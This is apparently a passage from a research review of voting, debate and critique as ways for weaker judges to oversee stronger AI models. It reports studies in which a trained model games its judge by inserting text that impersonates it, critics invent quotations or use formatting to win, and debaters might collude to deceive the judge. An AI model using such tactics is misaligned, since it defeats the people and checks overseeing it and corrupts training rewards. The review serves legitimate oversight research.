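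Voting also involved more discussion than consensus, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42. The extra discussion probably doesn't explain voting's lead, because in a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote.

The type of vote matters too. When agents could approve as many solutions as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of these votes produced no decision.

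In all of these votes, the agents spoke in turn, so their first answers were not independent, and later agents often just polished the first agent's draft. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. With the voting rules, it rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped conversing and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round.

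A vote over independent first answers remains the best starting point for language models. When people estimate quantities, the median of their last answers has a modest advantage. An organiser who takes the result from the last answers can still report the spread of the first ones.

A separate judge is most useful when participants still disagree at the end. Giving a judge every question seems riskier, since the Multi-Persona framework did poorly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Ban and colleagues sent only unresolved cases to a judge. Balanced accuracy over all cases was 95.1% when people decided the unresolved ones and 93.3% when another copy of the model did. On difficult cases, people's own balanced accuracy was 92.0% when they could read the debate and 87.3% when they could not.

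## Can debate and critique help people oversee stronger AI systems?

Debate and critique can help a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answers, but not reliably. They help most when a debater or critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it. One good criticism often helps as much as a longer exchange, and discussion among judges has mostly added nothing. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, although people need oversight most when the answers are unknown.

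### Two procedures called debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate procedure quite unlike that of Du and colleagues. Two models each answer a question and take turns making statements, and then a human judge decides which model wins. One model can win only if the other loses, so neither has a reason to agree.

The aim is to train models using the judge's verdict as the reward. Models trained this way should learn to give answers they can defend, so a user could then accept an answer without running the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

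Conformity threatens a group that votes on its members' final answers, because a right answer disappears from the vote when the model holding it switches to another. In a judged debate with assigned sides, neither debater can switch, so the judge hears the case for the right answer until the end. The judge can still pick the wrong side because it argued better, so accuracy depends on how much easier it is to argue for the right answer than for the wrong one.

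### When the debaters know more than the judge

Early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could see and quote from a long text that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

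Debating honestly is fairly easy when the text is hidden from the judge, because a debater can quote the passage that settles the question. Someone overseeing a much stronger AI system might instead see all the evidence but find it too difficult to follow.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine tasks before judges that ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, while in the other six the judge had the same information as the debaters.

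When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, but every judge did better still when it could read the article. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than when answering unaided, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges tended to accept the consultant's choice even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges rejected wrong choices much more often but were slightly less likely to accept right ones.

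Cutting the exchange from three turns to one had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues had found the same for reading comprehension.

### One criticism or several?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withheld no information from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would not score well.

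The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of stronger and weaker models, and had no effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. This helps in training, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise tended to summarise the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the three that benefited also had the most capable models.

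Further argument made almost no difference. In the pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they read rebuttals. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come simply from more text.

### When a model trains against the judge

A judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail once a model has learned which answers the judge rates highly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model and the judge could both see the whole problem, but the judge had no answer key.

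Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell, a problem called reward hacking. The model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate condition, a copy of the model criticised each solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

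Letting the model rebut the critic brought no further benefit with the normal judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Training with the weakened judge and rebuttals produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttals.

However, when arguing before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and both sides resorted to bold text and capital letters. An extra turn can therefore help a weak judge even when the debaters use dishonest or otherwise undesirable tactics.

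Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training with less compute by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge preferred. On difficult programming questions, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear difference. These results are tentative because the main experiments covered only 28 questions.

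### Do people judge debates better than models do?

Most of these experiments used weaker models in place of human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters were more capable than the judges but had no documents that were hidden from the judges. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

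Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The reported percentages imply that there were about 90 of them, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

Judgments made with high confidence were more often right. In a larger pool that included people from a group experiment, 61.3% of all judgments after debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold.

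Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from the debate than people did.

### Can a debater win by style?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges. Two models argued about who committed the crime in a detective story. The judges had not read the story and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

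The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring, which gives early information too much influence. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Across 369 judges, rewriting shifted choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four techniques seemed to shift choices in the same direction, but none had a statistically significant effect on its own.

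Suppose a judge would be right 60% of the time when both debaters argue plainly. A shift of this size would raise accuracy to about 69% if only the honest debater used these techniques, and lower it to about 51% if only the dishonest one did. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the experiment measures the effect of manipulation already selected for swaying model judges. It also used only four stories.

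Greater persuasiveness improves oversight only if it helps the side that is right more than the side that is wrong. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every model was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but on tasks with no hidden information, this advantage did not clearly grow with the model's overall skill. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) raises the related problem that a debater that believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one.

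Limiting the length of arguments removes one way to manipulate. In early runs of the mathematics experiment, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every case. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues point out that such limits can leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

### Should debaters cooperate instead?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced competitive debate with a joint search for the truth. Two models that disagree look for the point their disagreement depends on. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

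The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. Nobody hid any material from the judge. These are averages over two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
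| The more accurate model alone | 64.6% |

The fixed-side debates did no better than tossing a coin between the two models' answers, which would be right half the time. Cooperation did better, but on average it was slightly less accurate than the more accurate model's own first answer. It beat both the more accurate model and the separate arguments when GLM-4.6 was paired with Kimi K2 Thinking, but neither when GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4.

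The judge contributed very little. The models almost always agreed, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on whether the models corrected each other. For example, if a pair agrees on the right answer in 62 of 100 cases, agrees on a wrong one in 36 and still disagrees in the other 2, a judge that accepts every agreement can get at most 64 right.

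Jiang and colleagues recognise this risk and call a wrong consensus an "agreement trap". For GPT-4o and Claude, cooperation scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but debate scored about three points higher with stronger ones. Cooperation may therefore work better when the judge cannot assess the arguments, but such a judge is also the least able to detect a wrong consensus.

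### Finding faults without raising false alarms

In a paper first titled *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's work, either by collaborating or by arguing opposite sides. In the collaborative version, the models added missing evidence, acknowledged each other's valid points, and examined their own claims for weaknesses, while a program checked that their quotations were exact. One of the two models also served as the judge.

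The next table separates two aims that oversight has to balance. It shows averages across three tasks for GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama 3.1 70B. Both columns are calculated from the paper's published scores, which combine the two aims.

| | Faulty answers caught | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 88% | 65% |
| Competing models | 54% | 70% |
| Models seeking agreement | 92% | 65% |
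| Collaborating models | 95% | 64% |
| Human reviewers | 88% | 97% |

Competition made the pair miss nearly half of the faulty answers. Pairing GPT-4o-mini with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was even worse. The two models caught 88% and 73% of the faulty answers when working separately, but only 22% after competing. Competing debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims, and more rounds made their results worse.

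Chen and colleagues explain this with a model of "cheap talk", in which debaters face no penalty for sending misleading messages. If debaters care only about winning, in the worst case their messages carry no information about the truth, and a perfectly rational judge would ignore them. Real judges may believe the messages and do worse than that rational judge. In other settings, though, competition has produced useful arguments.

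Collaboration caught the most faulty answers, but over a third of its alarms were false. The paper's main score penalises missed faults more heavily than false alarms. This is reasonable when mistakes are dangerous, but it favours a reviewer that flags almost everything. Even on that score, collaborating models led those seeking agreement by only 1.4 points over ten runs.

The human reviewers caught as many faulty answers as GPT-4o-mini alone and raised hardly any false alarms. To help reviewers like these, an assistant would need to point out the faults they miss without making them reject good answers. We can't tell from the table whether an assistant would do this, because the people and the models worked separately.

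### Do critics help human reviewers?

Ban and colleagues' system provides some direct evidence that debate can help, since people judged difficult cases more accurately when they could read the models' arguments. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the models sometimes invented problems. One of those studies found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so improving both the critic and the model it critiques does not necessarily make oversight easier.

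In the programming and puzzle experiments, the critics mostly erred by missing wrong solutions, while the pairs in the table above raised many false alarms. Someone choosing an assistant would need to know how often it makes each kind of error on similar work.

A critic can also find a real fault but fail to convince the judge. When Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, critics often announced and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. The researchers suggest that this makes a judge suspicious of the valid criticism. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with an answer key and found that it could learn to recognise correct solutions but made slow progress when it had to convince the judge.

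*FindTheFlaws (2025)* provides solutions with annotated errors, which can help researchers check separately whether a critic identified the actual fault and whether the judge reached the right verdict. This distinction matters because a reviewer can correctly reject a faulty proof because of an invented error, but that reasoning will not work on the next proof.

### Should graders discuss their verdicts?

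A developer could also use several judges. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate, judge it privately, and then discuss it in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Among people who instead discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

The paper reports its largest gains for voting, where group accuracy rose from 43.1% before reading a debate to 62.5% afterwards. Most of that rise comes from the debate, because the average person in the pool was right 61.3% of the time after reading one, and voting added only about one percentage point. Weighting votes by confidence raised group accuracy to 65.3%.

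The researchers also tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some copies to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. Most copies held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half, so the design itself kept the accuracy of votes near 50%. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, as one would expect from this design.

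When the panels had to reach consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 54% of the time, compared with 25% when consensus was optional. Judges are therefore vulnerable to conformity even if the debaters have fixed positions.

Discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that mixed five different models. In these panels, minority judges who were right gave up their verdict 11% of the time, while those who were wrong accepted the right verdict 28% of the time. Among copies of Claude, minority judges who were right gave up their verdict 17% of the time, and those who were wrong accepted the right one only 9% of the time. So only the mixed panels met the condition for a useful round.

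The mixed panels also differed in that their members had individual personas and some came from stronger models. The researchers did not test a vote in the mixed panels, so a vote without discussion might have produced the same six-point rise.

### What if the graders share a blind spot?

Chen and colleagues found that errors overlap less between models from different companies, which is a reason to mix them. But mixing has limits, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

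Suppose each of three graders accepts 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. But if one wrong answer in ten fools every similar grader, they will all accept at least 10% of wrong answers, no matter how many similar graders we add.

Training can make the problem worse, because rewarding a model for approval also rewards wrong answers that fool the judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct (2026)*, a small Qwen model was trained with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of its own answers it approved on school mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After training, its answers also misled other judges. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not rise in this way and accuracy improved slightly.

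A panel of graders can have a much higher error rate on answers from a model trained to satisfy it than on ordinary answers. Keeping one grader out of the model's training would provide a partial check, but only if that grader did not miss the same errors as the others.

### Which lessons from Delphi and model debates have researchers tested here?

The evidence on anonymity is mostly indirect, while several experiments have tested shared arguments and stopping rules.

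| | Judged debate | Panel of graders | Assisted reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Indirect: these experiments did not compare named with unnamed debaters | Indirect: findings come from Delphi panels and from debates between models | Indirect: these experiments did not vary what reviewers knew about the critic |
| Shared reasons | Direct: judges gave verdicts with and without arguments, with mixed results | Direct: discussion did not help people or copies of one model, but may help mixed panels | Some direct evidence that people find more faults, but most recent tests used model judges |
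| Stopping rule | Direct: extra turns usually added little, with some gains for weak judges or under training | Direct: requiring consensus reduced accuracy in a panel of copies | Indirect: the finding that one critique is enough comes from model judges |

Even the direct tests leave two questions unanswered. Graders in a discussion see one another's verdicts and reasons together, so comparing discussion with a vote does not show whether the verdicts or the reasons changed their minds. The cooperative protocol stopped when the models agreed, but the researchers did not compare stopping at agreement with using a fixed number of turns.

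### What if a participant has its own aims?

Delphi panels and benchmark debates are mostly designed for participants that try to give the right answer. A participant that deliberately promotes a wrong answer can do much more damage than one that is merely mistaken. In the earlier example, a majority vote of three agents, each right 60% of the time, is right 64.8% of the time. If one agent always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both other agents are, which happens 36% of the time.

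Such an agent could do even more harm if the members revise their answers, because it could claim high confidence, repeat the majority's mistake or keep arguing until a correct dissenter gives in. The cooperative protocol is vulnerable to the same problem, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume that the participants generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

Judged debate is better suited to selfish participants, because each side is meant to argue to win. But it depends on the two sides really opposing each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. If a critic kept quiet about a fault, the judge would be no better informed, and the critic's agreement could make the answer look safer.

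In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. During training, the model stopped following this instruction and recovered almost the same peak accuracy as usual, because solving the problems was an easier way to win. With the weakened judge, the misleading critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse. The model's recovery is encouraging about the incentives, but an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has already learned, and the researchers call this a relatively mild test.

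Missing answer keys are a harder problem. In mathematics and programming, researchers can use an answer key to measure how often a judge is wrong, even when the judge cannot see the key. On a research plan or a political question, a sound argument may be hard to tell from a merely plausible one, and there may be no way to score the verdict afterwards. Michael and colleagues add that on some questions, both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow.

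Researchers can approximate the oversight of stronger systems by hiding a known answer from the models and judges until the experiment ends. They can then reward a debater for misleading the judge and measure how often it succeeds. This tests strategic behaviour directly, but only on questions that someone has already answered.
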